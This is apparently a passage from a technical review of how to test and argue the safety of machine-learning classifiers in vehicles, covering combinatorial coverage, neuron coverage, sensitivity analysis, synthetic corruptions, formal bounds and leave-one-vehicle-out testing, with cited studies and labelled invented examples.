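The case for a small t comes from ordinary software. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites reports that interactions of two, three or four components account for most software faults. But people wrote the rules of those programs, whereas a learned classifier can combine all its inputs at once. A safety case that relies on covering pairs therefore needs its own evidence that larger combinations don't matter.

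### Comparing one data set with another

A robustness claim depends less on how much of everything the data contain than on whether the field contains things that the training data lack. Set difference combinatorial coverage, or SDCC, compares two data sets directly:

SDCCₜ(A, B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| ÷ |Aₜ|

The numerator is the number of t-way combinations that appear in A but not in B. If A is the field data and B is the training data, a value of 0 means the training data contained every combination in the field data, and 1 means it contained none of them.

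Suppose the engineers in the invented example have data from two of the three vehicle variants, covering every pair those variants allow, and now install the classifier in the third. Full data from the new car would contain 132 pairs. The old data contain the 115 that involve only the other five factors, but not the 17 that combine the new variant with a tyre size, compound, speed band, surface or water depth. SDCC is therefore 17/132, or about 0.13.

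In every sample from the new car, 5 of the 15 pairs are uncovered, so this result does not mean that the old data are 87 percent sufficient. A safety case should also report the share of samples with at least one uncovered combination, which here is 100 percent, next to SDCC. SDCC also depends on the choice of t. If the old data also cover every triple they can, SDCC is 115/502, or 0.23, for triples and 1 for full combinations, with the same cars and the same classifier.

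### The rotated digits

Cody and colleagues showed early on that SDCC can be related to errors. They trained a neural network to read 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images they had rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors rather than by its pixels: which digit it showed, whether that digit had a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9 counted), how dark the image was, and its "region". To define the regions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They then reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 equal regions.

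The table gives the network's accuracy at each angle, with the SDCC for pairs calculated in both directions.

| Rotation (degrees) | Accuracy | Share of upright combinations missing from rotated images | Share of rotated combinations missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
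| 75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The third column, which counts combinations that appear in training but not in use, rises steadily as accuracy falls. Those combinations can't cause errors, so the column measures a symptom of the shift. It may still be useful as a warning, but it doesn't identify the inputs that will go wrong. A safety engineer would look at the last column, because it counts conditions that the network meets without having trained on them. Beyond 15 degrees, that column shows no clear trend.

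Sorting individual images worked better. Cody and colleagues called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was missing from the upright data. At 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76 percent of the 9,625 covered images and 51 percent of the 375 uncovered ones. Accuracy was also lower on uncovered images at every other angle. But coverage gave little protection against errors. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were covered, and the network misread 79 percent of them.

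When the team left out the region factor in initial experiments, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. Rotating an image doesn't change its digit or loop and hardly changes its darkness, so these factors can't be used to detect rotation. Similarly, if a camera classifier's factors are road type, weather and time of day, mounting the camera 20 centimetres lower on a new car model doesn't change coverage by those factors. Engineers need at least one factor that changes with each shift they want to detect. They can take it from their comparison of development, test and field conditions or calculate it from the inputs.

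The autoencoder is an example of a calculated factor, and it picked up rotation without being given it as a factor. Its drawback is that its regions don't correspond to conditions an engineer could send a driver out to record. The region also wasn't sufficient by itself. When the team counted every image in a region as uncovered if the region contained one uncovered image, the difference at 30 degrees shrank to 0.80 against 0.69, and at 75 and 90 degrees the images counted as uncovered were slightly easier. Two of the other factors, digit and loop, come from the correct answer, so they would be unavailable in the field until somebody had labelled the data.

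The team also tested two networks on images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. One was trained only on images at 15 degrees, the other on images at 0, 15 and 30. SDCC was almost the same for both, 0.078 and 0.070, but the number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232, and accuracy on covered images rose from 0.75 to 0.85. This is weak evidence that coverage made the second network better, because its training set was a third larger and included one of the three test angles. The comparison does show that a share of combinations is a poor proxy for a share of samples.

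When Cody and colleagues retrained the upright network only on uncovered images from 60, 75 or 90 degrees, its accuracy at that angle didn't improve. They suggest that these images are edge cases, and that training on edge cases alone doesn't raise average performance.

Cody and Freeman later tested the measure on six small public data sets, from wine chemistry to breast cancer. They calculated SDCC between the training data and the test samples a classifier got right, and again between the training data and the samples it got wrong. They took a larger difference between the two values to mean that SDCC was better at predicting errors. The result depended heavily on the data set. When they replaced the original features with features learned to separate the classes, the difference stayed the same or grew in 15 of 18 cases.

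Part of that difference may come from group size. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group, and a small group misses more combinations than a large one simply because it has fewer samples. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so its two groups are very unequal in size, and the difference in missing combinations grew with accuracy. The difference nearly disappeared only for a classifier that was right 48 percent of the time, whose groups were about equal in size. Comparing equally large random samples from each group would show whether group size explains part of the difference.

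### Coverage inside the network

Software engineers have long measured how many lines of a program their tests run, but this is nearly useless for a neural network because almost any input runs every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In three digit-reading networks, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of neurons, which suggested that ordinary testing left much of a network's behaviour unexplored.

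Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, objected that such criteria divide a network's internal states into very fine cells in which adversarial inputs are everywhere and natural inputs are rare. They argued that a search for high coverage therefore finds errors because it resembles an attack, not because coverage itself helps. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found at most a weak correlation between coverage and robustness, and where one existed, higher neuron coverage went with lower robustness. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* reported that raising coverage reduced the number of defects detected and made the inputs less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several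 coverage criteria with the number of faults that subsets of test data revealed, and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of fault detection.

Two replies defend part of the idea. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, arguing that input factors are equivalent to a network's first layer. This is a stretch, because Li and colleagues were criticising coverage of neurons, while the digit experiment supports a different measure, coverage of the input factors digit, loop, darkness and region. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the usual retraining against gradient-based attacks doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover. Coverage-driven testing may therefore find errors that other methods miss, even if it finds fewer errors overall.

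Researchers have also tried to design better criteria, such as NLC (2023), which drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that the score can fall when a team adds tests. For example, two inputs that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors address this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42 percent.

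Kim and colleagues also point out that most studies in this dispute use adversarial examples as their faults, so there is less evidence against neuron coverage as a guide to natural errors than one would expect from the number of critical papers. They add that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set made up only of edge cases might find many faults while covering little.

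The latest large comparison of coverage metrics, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), is on language models. It compared inputs that fooled a model with inputs that only contained random noise. The fooling inputs raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than the noisy ones, so the metrics responded to novelty and hardly at all to error. They were better at measuring the diversity of a test set, which they tracked in 26 of 33 configurations.

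The most serious objection to using neuron coverage to support a robustness claim is that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024). Neurons respond to features that the network learned. If no training image contained snow, the network may have no neuron for snow, and a test set without snow can then reach 100 percent coverage. Neuron coverage can help a team drop redundant tests, but it can't reveal a field condition that is missing from both training and testing, which is the reviewer's concern.

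### Covering an operational design domain

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole ODD with "completeness and representativeness". Data is complete if it contains the required combinations of parameter values, and representative if those combinations appear in the right proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters but doesn't specify how to quantify either property.

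The same group at the German Aerospace Center worked through the completeness half for a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides each of five parameters into bins: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until closest approach, and 9 for the previous advice to the pilot. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

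They then removed combinations that can't physically lead to a near-collision. If one aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute and the other flies level, their altitude difference can shrink by at most about 53 feet per second. Aircraft more than about 633 feet apart vertically ten seconds before closest approach therefore can't come within the 100 feet that counts as a near-collision. They also removed combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart. This is a good way to shorten a list because a reviewer can check the arithmetic instead of trusting someone's sense of what is likely.

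These two rules cut the space by 60 percent, from 192,000 combinations to 76,416. The team made the earlier cut, from 55 million to 192,000, by merging bins rather than by excluding harmless encounters. They put all the previous advice into one bin and did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed, which their scenarios held fixed. Even complete coverage of the 76,416 combinations would therefore provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends, and the safety case would have to exclude them from its claim.

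The team had 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects, which covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent, with an average of about 305 rows in each. After the cuts, coverage was 2.62 percent, so more than two thirds of the covered combinations didn't matter. Nobody had designed the old simulations for coverage. The useful result is the list of empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

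A test set that covers all the required combinations of conditions is usually not representative. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected test data to contain all pairs of conditions, then all triples, then all combinations of four, and the selection resembled the training data less as the requirement became stricter. The pass rate on such a set therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate in the field. For that estimate, engineers need to weight the conditions by how often they occur.

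When the test data do come from ordinary driving, they can also be used to estimate how much is missing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, borrow a method that ecologists use for undiscovered species. If n independent samples contain f₁ conditions that appear exactly once, the probability that the next sample brings an unseen condition is about

f₁ ÷ n

Suppose 200 randomly chosen drives include 30 whose combination of conditions occurs in no other drive. Each of those 30 combinations would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199 drives, so about 15 percent of future drives should have a new combination. This estimate doesn't work for drives that engineers planned for pairwise coverage, because nearly every full combination then appears once by design.

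Pal and colleagues extend the idea to conditions with too few samples, such as fewer than five. For a wristband that recognises its wearer's activity, they report that about 95 percent of use falls into such conditions. That figure depends on how finely they divided the conditions, because with fine enough divisions almost any data set has fewer than five samples of almost every condition. The figure is meaningful only if each division marks a difference that could affect the classifier.

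All these metrics take the list of factors as given. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two metrics by de Gelder and colleagues, one of which instead measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories. If 8 percent of field recordings fit no category, even a high coverage figure has the wrong denominator, because the catalogue is incomplete.

### When to stop testing

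*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, reports that testing in neural network research usually ends when coverage reaches a preset threshold or the computing budget runs out. A threshold works only if the metric has a known maximum and never falls when the team adds tests. Combination counts meet both conditions, but NLC meets neither.

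Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a more demanding rule for testing driving software in simulators that generate traffic scenes. A team may stop when all of these hold:

- coverage has grown by less than a set amount over the most recent runs;
- those runs have revealed fewer than a set number of new kinds of failure;
- the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrower than a set width;
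- the share of runs with simulator errors is below a limit;
- no required condition remains untested.

They also separate the conditions a team requested from those it got, and count only plausible, non-duplicate runs. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. In their main trial, the simulator fully delivered 304 of 360 requested runs. Test tracks have the same problem. A team that orders one millimetre of water may get 0.6 millimetres on part of the track, so it should calculate coverage from measured conditions, not from the test plan.

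The rule's weak point is that growth can level off because the testing has become repetitive, for instance because all the test cars have the same suspension. Only the last condition on the list guards against this, and only if the team has entered suspension as a factor. The team also chooses the limits, and it should fix them before testing begins, along with the bins and the value of t, because afterwards it could always choose thresholds that the results meet.

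*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) uses both coverage and predictability to decide when to stop testing. The method divides the space of scenarios into a grid and trains a second model, which needs less compute, to predict how the driving system will behave at each point. Testing stops when the tests occupy enough of the grid and the second model predicts well on test results held back from its training. This is more informative than coverage alone because it uses the test results. But good predictions at tested points don't rule out a small region between them where the system behaves differently.

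Companies seem to have no settled rule for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method. Some use coverage and performance measures, some check results against requirements set beforehand, and two said they rely partly on experience when the boundary is unclear. Two described looking for a kind of saturation, where behaviour stays as expected as the mileage grows. Time and money also influence when testing ends. Nine interviews can't represent an industry, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a coverage target in a safety case is based on an accepted standard.

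### Recognising an empty coverage figure

The easiest way to get a high coverage score is to use coarse bins. If one bin holds all water depths from 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres, a single test at 0.6 counts as covering it, even though Schmiedel's tyres only began to differ somewhere between 0.6 and 1.0. Pal and colleagues point out that merging conditions can only make the gap look smaller. A reviewer can ask for the same calculation with narrower bins. In the invented example, splitting each of the four water depth bins in two raises the number of pairs from 166 to 230. If the tests used only one depth within each old bin, coverage drops from 100 to 72 percent with the same data.

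Irrelevant factors raise the score too. In the example, the old data contain 149 of the 166 pairs before anyone has driven the new car, so total coverage is 90 percent even though a third of the vehicle variants are missing. If the team adds five two-valued factors that don't affect tyre noise, such as light or dark paint, and the old drives happen to include all their pairs except those involving the new car, coverage rises to 93 percent without any extra drives. The reviewer should ask for coverage broken down by factor, which would show zero for the new variant. The reviewer can also compare the classifier's performance on covered and uncovered samples, as Cody and colleagues did. If it does no worse on the uncovered samples, the factors probably don't capture what makes an input difficult.

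The number of samples in each cell, meaning each combination of bins, is just as important. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point, and they state that this shows only that somebody tested there. If a classifier fails 10 percent of the time in a cell, one test there has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and a team needs 29 independent tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A hundred overlapping windows from one drive don't count as a hundred independent tests. Coverage is the same whether the classifier passed or failed, so the reviewer needs a table alongside the percentage that gives the number of separate drives and errors in each cell.

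## Measuring how strongly each condition affects the classifier

Besides coverage, engineers need to measure how much each condition changes the error rate, which is called sensitivity analysis. Teams can use the results to decide how to allocate test drives and to argue in a safety case that a difference between two cars is too small to matter.

### From a condition to an error curve

The engineers start with a factor from the domain model and a range of values it can take in use. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) draws on a list of factors that degrade a car camera's image. These include scratches and dirt from use, and differences between supposedly identical cameras, such as a lens slightly out of line with the sensor.

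The range tested for each condition should come from measurements where possible. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) at General Motors covered a camera's lens and measured the image noise at different gains (gain is the amplification a camera applies in poor light). They then added that much noise to synthetic images of traffic signs and lights. An exaggerated range gives dramatic results that are of little use for judging real cars. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) blurred photographs with simulated lens faults, and one standard network lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy at the strongest setting. They note that real lenses blur a whole image less than their strongest settings do.

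Next, the engineers vary the factor and keep everything else the same. They can alter existing recordings, render a scene again in a simulator, or make the change in the real world and repeat the drive. Changing the tyres on a real vehicle includes effects that nobody thought to model, but the weather may also change between the two drives.

They then plot the dangerous error rate, which for the tyre-noise classifier is the share of wet-road samples it labels "dry". Overall accuracy could hide a rise in this rate. If worn tyres made the classifier output "dry" more often on every road, it would recognise more dry roads but miss more wet ones, and its accuracy might not change.

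Finally, the engineers find where the curve crosses the limit in the safety requirement, using the upper end of the uncertainty interval around each point. If it crosses at a tread depth of 3 millimetres, the claim can only cover tyres with more tread than that.

The limit may itself depend on the factor. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied how well five object detectors recognise a stop sign in a driving simulator. They worked at NIST, the American standards institute, and took their limit from the car's stopping distance in metres:

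stopping distance = s × r ÷ 3.6 + s² ÷ (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. Vassilev and colleagues also used this dry-road distance in simulated rain, so the detectors could pass in a rainy scene and still recognise the sign too late for the car to stop.

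### One factor at a time, or several

The cheapest design starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time. Its weakness shows in an invented case with these dangerous error rates and a limit of 3 percent:

| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| New tyres | 1% | 2% |
| Worn tyres | 2% | 12% |

A team that changes one factor at a time never tests worn tyres at high speed. It finds that each factor adds one percentage point to a starting rate of 1 percent, so it predicts 3 percent for both together, when the true rate is 12 percent. It therefore wrongly concludes that the classifier just meets the limit.

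A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels, so the number of tests grows quickly as factors are added. Vassilev and colleagues varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign. This required 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, whereas changing one factor at a time would have taken 14. Fog and low light had the greatest effect, and one detector's confidence varied most when dense fog coincided with night. Running 972 scenarios is feasible in a simulator but not on a test track, so teams often use single-factor tests to choose a few factors and then test those in combination. This can discard a factor that matters only in combination with another.

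A team may need fewer samples than it expects. In the invented case, about 150 independent samples in each of the four cells would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. But distinguishing a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent one takes about 2,300 samples in each cell.

A variance breakdown shows how much of the variation in the error rate comes from each factor. If the four cells are equally common, the mean error rate is 4.25 percent. It averages 7 percent with worn tyres and 1.5 percent with new ones, each 2.75 points from the mean, so tyres contribute a variance of 2.75² = 7.56. Speed contributes the same. Adding both effects to the mean predicts 9.75 percent for worn tyres at high speed, which is 2.25 points too low, and the predictions for the other cells are also off by 2.25 points. The interaction therefore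 contributes 2.25² = 5.06. Out of a total of 20.19, the shares are

tyres 37%, speed 37%, interaction 25%

These shares are called Sobol indices, and *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) places them among the recommended methods. Dividing every error rate by ten would leave them unchanged, so they don't measure risk. They also depend on how common each condition is. If one sample in ten involves worn tyres and, independently, one in ten involves high speed, the interaction's share rises to 50 percent.

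*Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (Bahr, Poßner et al., 2025) calculates such shares for a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories. Bahr and colleagues took photographs at 100 combinations of lighting and rotation, fitted a polynomial to the classifier's outputs and derived the shares from its coefficients. Brightness accounted for 23 percent of the variance, rotation for 37 percent and their interaction for 40 percent. The polynomial had a relative error of 0.23, so these shares are rough, and the researchers don't know whether they hold for other inputs.

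They also analysed the log-odds of the classifier's output probability (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p)) instead of an error rate. In the invented case, the interaction's share falls from 25 to about 10 percent if the team converts its error rates to log-odds, so a safety case that quotes such shares should state which quantity they describe.

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured an interaction between blur and noise in satellite images of ships. The table gives the AP50 of three object detectors. AP50 is a version of mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 percent, where higher is better. It counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. The second-last column is a prediction made by adding the separate losses from blur and noise.

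| Detector and pixel size on the ground | Normal image | Worst blur | Worst noise | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, 1 m | 38.3 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 23.0 |
| YOLOv5s, 2 m | 32.0 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| YOLOX-S, 1 m | 33.6 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 25.1 |
| YOLOX-S, 2 m | 30.1 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 16.8 |
| NanoDet, 1 m | 27.1 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
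| NanoDet, 2 m | 24.6 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 13.1 |

In five of the six rows, blur and noise together lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for any single row is weak, because each score comes from one training run, and making the images slightly worse sometimes raised a score by almost 4 points. The exception, YOLOv5s at 2 metres, shows that an interaction can disappear when a third factor changes.

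### Sensors, lenses and windscreens

A windscreen is curved, so it acts as an extra lens for a camera behind it, and its shape differs between car models. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, simulated many windscreens and applied their distortions to the input of two networks that interpret street scenes. Defocus reduced the networks' performance more than astigmatism, which blurs an image more in one direction than another. They also cite an earlier study in which windscreen optics lowered the accuracy of traffic-sign classification by up to ten percent.

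Their most useful result for a safety case is that neither of two measures used to specify windscreens reliably predicted how well the networks performed. Carmakers commonly specify refractive power, and suppliers of driver-assistance systems have begun to specify the contrast a windscreen preserves at one level of fine detail. A new windscreen could therefore meet its specification and still make the classifier worse. The Strehl ratio, which compares contrast across all levels of detail with that of perfect optics, was a better predictor.

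One of the networks also became more overconfident as the distortion grew, so a safeguard that reacts to low confidence would miss more of its errors. In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) reduced this overconfidence by feeding a description of the optics into the step that corrects the network's confidence. To use this method in a new car, engineers would need to know the optics of its windscreen.

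In the General Motors study by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, noise had little effect on detection in most comparisons up to a gain of 40 decibels, but it caused a clear loss at 48. The shape and size of the lens opening made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because the study had only five results per setting, too few for a significance test to reliably detect a moderate loss. A safety case needs an upper bound on the loss, such as "no more than one percentage point with 95 percent confidence".

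The ship and General Motors studies also trained a new network for each image quality, 80 networks in the General Motors study. They show how well a network can learn to work with a poorer camera. A carmaker that moves an existing classifier to a new car needs to know how much accuracy a fixed network loses when the image quality differs from its training images, and that loss could be much larger. *RAWild* (2026) reports that detection accuracy drops sharply when colour temperature, exposure or the sensor's bit depth (the number of brightness levels it records) departs from the training setting.

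Poorer optics can raise a network's score as well as lower it. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, lists one experiment in which a simulated lens reduced a detection score from 61 percent to between 54 and 55 percent, and another in which a mild aberration raised the score in most cases across six networks.

### Whether artificial corruptions predict real losses

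Much of this research grew out of a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who added artificial noise, blur, snow and fog to ordinary photographs. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives their definition of corruption robustness as the classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions. Researchers usually weight the corruptions equally. Nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world, according to the paper, so this average doesn't estimate an error rate in the field.

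Newer data sets are closer to driving. *DRIVE-C* (2026) contains ten recorded driving scenes, each with 12 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, for a total of 610 clips including the originals. A team can compare results on the same traffic, but can't use the set to study interactions between corruptions, such as blur and noise, because each altered clip has only one.

The old benchmark also represents real lenses poorly. It simulates defocus with a uniform disk of blur, but real lens faults produce lopsided blur whose shape differs between colours. Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on both kinds of blur, matched for size. The networks' accuracy and ranking both differed considerably, so the researchers call the disk a weak proxy.

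*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificially corrupted images and photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. Across the networks, the average score on artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night.

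They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, which is reasonable for choosing between networks. But a safety case has to show how much one particular classifier loses, and a correlation doesn't provide that figure. If every network lost 5 points in artificial fog and 25 in real fog, the correlation could still be perfect. Before relying on an artificial corruption, a team should measure the classifier's loss at several real values of the factor and check that the artificial version produces a similar loss.

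### When a team can test less

Dropping a factor requires evidence that it has little effect, alone or in combination with other factors. Bahr and colleagues also studied a classifier of weld defects, for which rotation explained 11 percent of the variance alone and 30 percent with all its interactions included. A team that looked only at the 11 percent might drop rotation too readily.

A smooth, interpretable model can also let engineers skip values between two tested extremes, as the tyre-noise team argued. To do this rigorously, they need a bound on how quickly the classifier's score can change. Let m be the distance between a wet-road sound and the dry prototype, minus the threshold. The output is correctly "not dry" as long as m is above zero. If m changes by at most L for each km/h, then at every speed between a and b

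m ≥ (m(a) + m(b) − L × (b − a)) ÷ 2

Suppose m is 5 at 80 km/h and 3 at 120 km/h. With L = 0.1, m can't fall below (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2, so the classifier won't wrongly label this sound "dry" at any speed in between. With L = 0.25, the formula gives −1, so the team has to test more speeds.

Even a smooth model can switch from "not dry" to "dry" after a very small change if the input is close to the decision boundary, for example when m is only 0.05. The bound must also apply to the physical factor, because a classifier may respond smoothly to sound while the sound itself changes abruptly with water depth, as the signal from Schmiedel's winter tyre did.

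Making a signal stronger can lower a classifier's confidence, although engineers sometimes assume that stronger signals are always easier to recognise and that testing the weakest one is therefore enough. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a network that detects wildfires in infrared images from aircraft. It used a solver, a program that searches for a mathematical proof or a counterexample, to check whether making a fire up to twice as intense could lower the network's confidence below its starting value. The solver found that it could for 877 of 2,011 images (44 percent), though the confidence may still have been high enough to raise an alarm.

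### What formal bounds prove

A solver can also prove local robustness, meaning that the classifier gives the same label to every input in a small region around a chosen one. With M(x) for the output as before, x₀ for the chosen input and ε for the size of the region, the statement is

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: M(x) = M(x₀)

A proof that the classifier gives the same label throughout a region covers more inputs than any number of tests could. But that label may be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the region. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is less useful than the proportion of inputs on which the classifier fails. For a claim about reliability, engineers also need to know how often the inputs in each region occur in use.

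A new vehicle usually takes the input far outside the region that a proof covers. Suppose the proof covers changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels in each pixel. If a slightly different mounting shifts the image by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of a black-and-white sign can change by more than 200 levels. A new camera position, which *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) treats as a domain gap, changes the image even more.

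Proving a statement about the physical factor itself makes more sense. Refaeli and colleagues tried this for blur, which differs slightly even between sensors of the same model. They trained a small network to imitate the manufacturer's formula for how each sensor spreads the light of a distant fire over neighbouring pixels, and connected this network to the fire classifier. They then used the solver to check whether the classifier would detect the fire for every combination of position, blur and intensity in the permitted range.

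The solver proved this for 548 of the 2,011 images and found counterexamples for 212. For the other 1,251, or 62 percent, it reached no answer within four hours. The classifier had only about 92,000 parameters and took two 25 × 25 pixel frames as input, so larger camera networks will probably be harder to verify. The proofs also rely on the imitation of the blur formula, whose error was below the sensor's noise in tests but which had not been formally verified. The team can't count the unresolved images as passes in a safety case, so it would have to cover them with tests or simplify the question until the solver can answer it.

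## Testing on other vehicles and sensor layouts

Sensitivity tests change a few chosen factors and hold the rest fixed, but a new car model changes many at once, possibly including some that nobody has listed. Engineers therefore also test the classifier on whole vehicles absent from its training data, a form of domain variation. Most published results come from object detectors in simulators, so they are more useful for learning how to run such tests than for estimating how much accuracy a tyre-noise or road-grip classifier would lose.

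### Leaving one vehicle out

Suppose a team has labelled recordings from K vehicles. It sets vehicle k aside, trains a classifier on the other K − 1 and measures the error rate, eₖ, on vehicle k. It repeats this for each of the other vehicles. Each error rate estimates how well the training method works for a vehicle that supplied no training data.

Pooling all the recordings and picking test samples at random is easier, but the score then covers only cars in the training data, just as the higher scores in the New York study covered only cameras in the training data. In a hypothetical case with five cars, a random split might give an error rate of 2 percent, while leaving each car out of training in turn and testing on it gives 3, 3, 4, 3 and 15 percent. The fifth car has a differently shaped wheel housing, and the classifier works well on it only after training on it. The random split can't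 reveal this, because the training data always includes recordings from the fifth car.

*Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in tests of software that recognises the same vehicle in different pictures. Common data sets have cars of the same make, model and colour in both the training and the test images, which rewards memorising. Most leading methods struggled with vehicle types they hadn't trained on. *Out the Window* (2019) tested a classifier of activities in security video on scenes held out of its training, and the classifier's scores for turning vehicles fell by more than 30 points on average. A network that is always shown the same junctions can learn where the turning lanes are instead of what a turn looks like.

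Leaving a vehicle out of training shows how a classifier handles an unfamiliar vehicle only if nothing else links that vehicle to the training data. *VTT* (2026) uses real driving data from 167 car models to train a classifier that infers a car's size and powertrain from its motion. The main test holds out whole car models, and the training data also exclude any group of linked drives that includes a held-out model. A second test holds out drivers but not car models, which helps to separate the effect of an unfamiliar car from that of an unfamiliar driver.

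Choosing between versions of a classifier needs the same care. In the validation set of *VTT*, 53 of the 56 car models also occur in training, so *VTT* chooses between versions using separate splits that keep car models apart. If a team instead tries 20 versions and keeps the one that does best on the car left out for testing, that car has become part of development.

A reviewer should look at the result for each vehicle as well as the mean. *Autoencoder Based Inter-Vehicle Generalization for In-Cabin Occupant Classification* (2021) trained classifiers on images from one car's interior and tested them on nine other cars. The results varied considerably with the training car. One classifier had similar accuracy in two unfamiliar cars, a Ford Escape and a Toyota Hilux, but made different mistakes in each. In the Escape it labelled many occupied seats as empty and did worse on adults, while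 in the Hilux it more often labelled infant seats as unoccupied. These errors have different consequences if the output controls an airbag.

Even a well-run test that leaves out each vehicle in turn has two limits. First, it evaluates K classifiers, but the product will normally use another one, trained on all K vehicles. The test therefore supports a claim about the training method, and the finished classifier still needs a test on a car that played no part in development. Second, the result depends on how different the vehicles are. Leaving out one of three nearly identical SUVs is hardly stricter than a random split. How many vehicles are enough is a statistical question, and taking thousands of samples from one car doesn't increase the number of vehicles tested.

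### The same streets from an SUV and a subcompact

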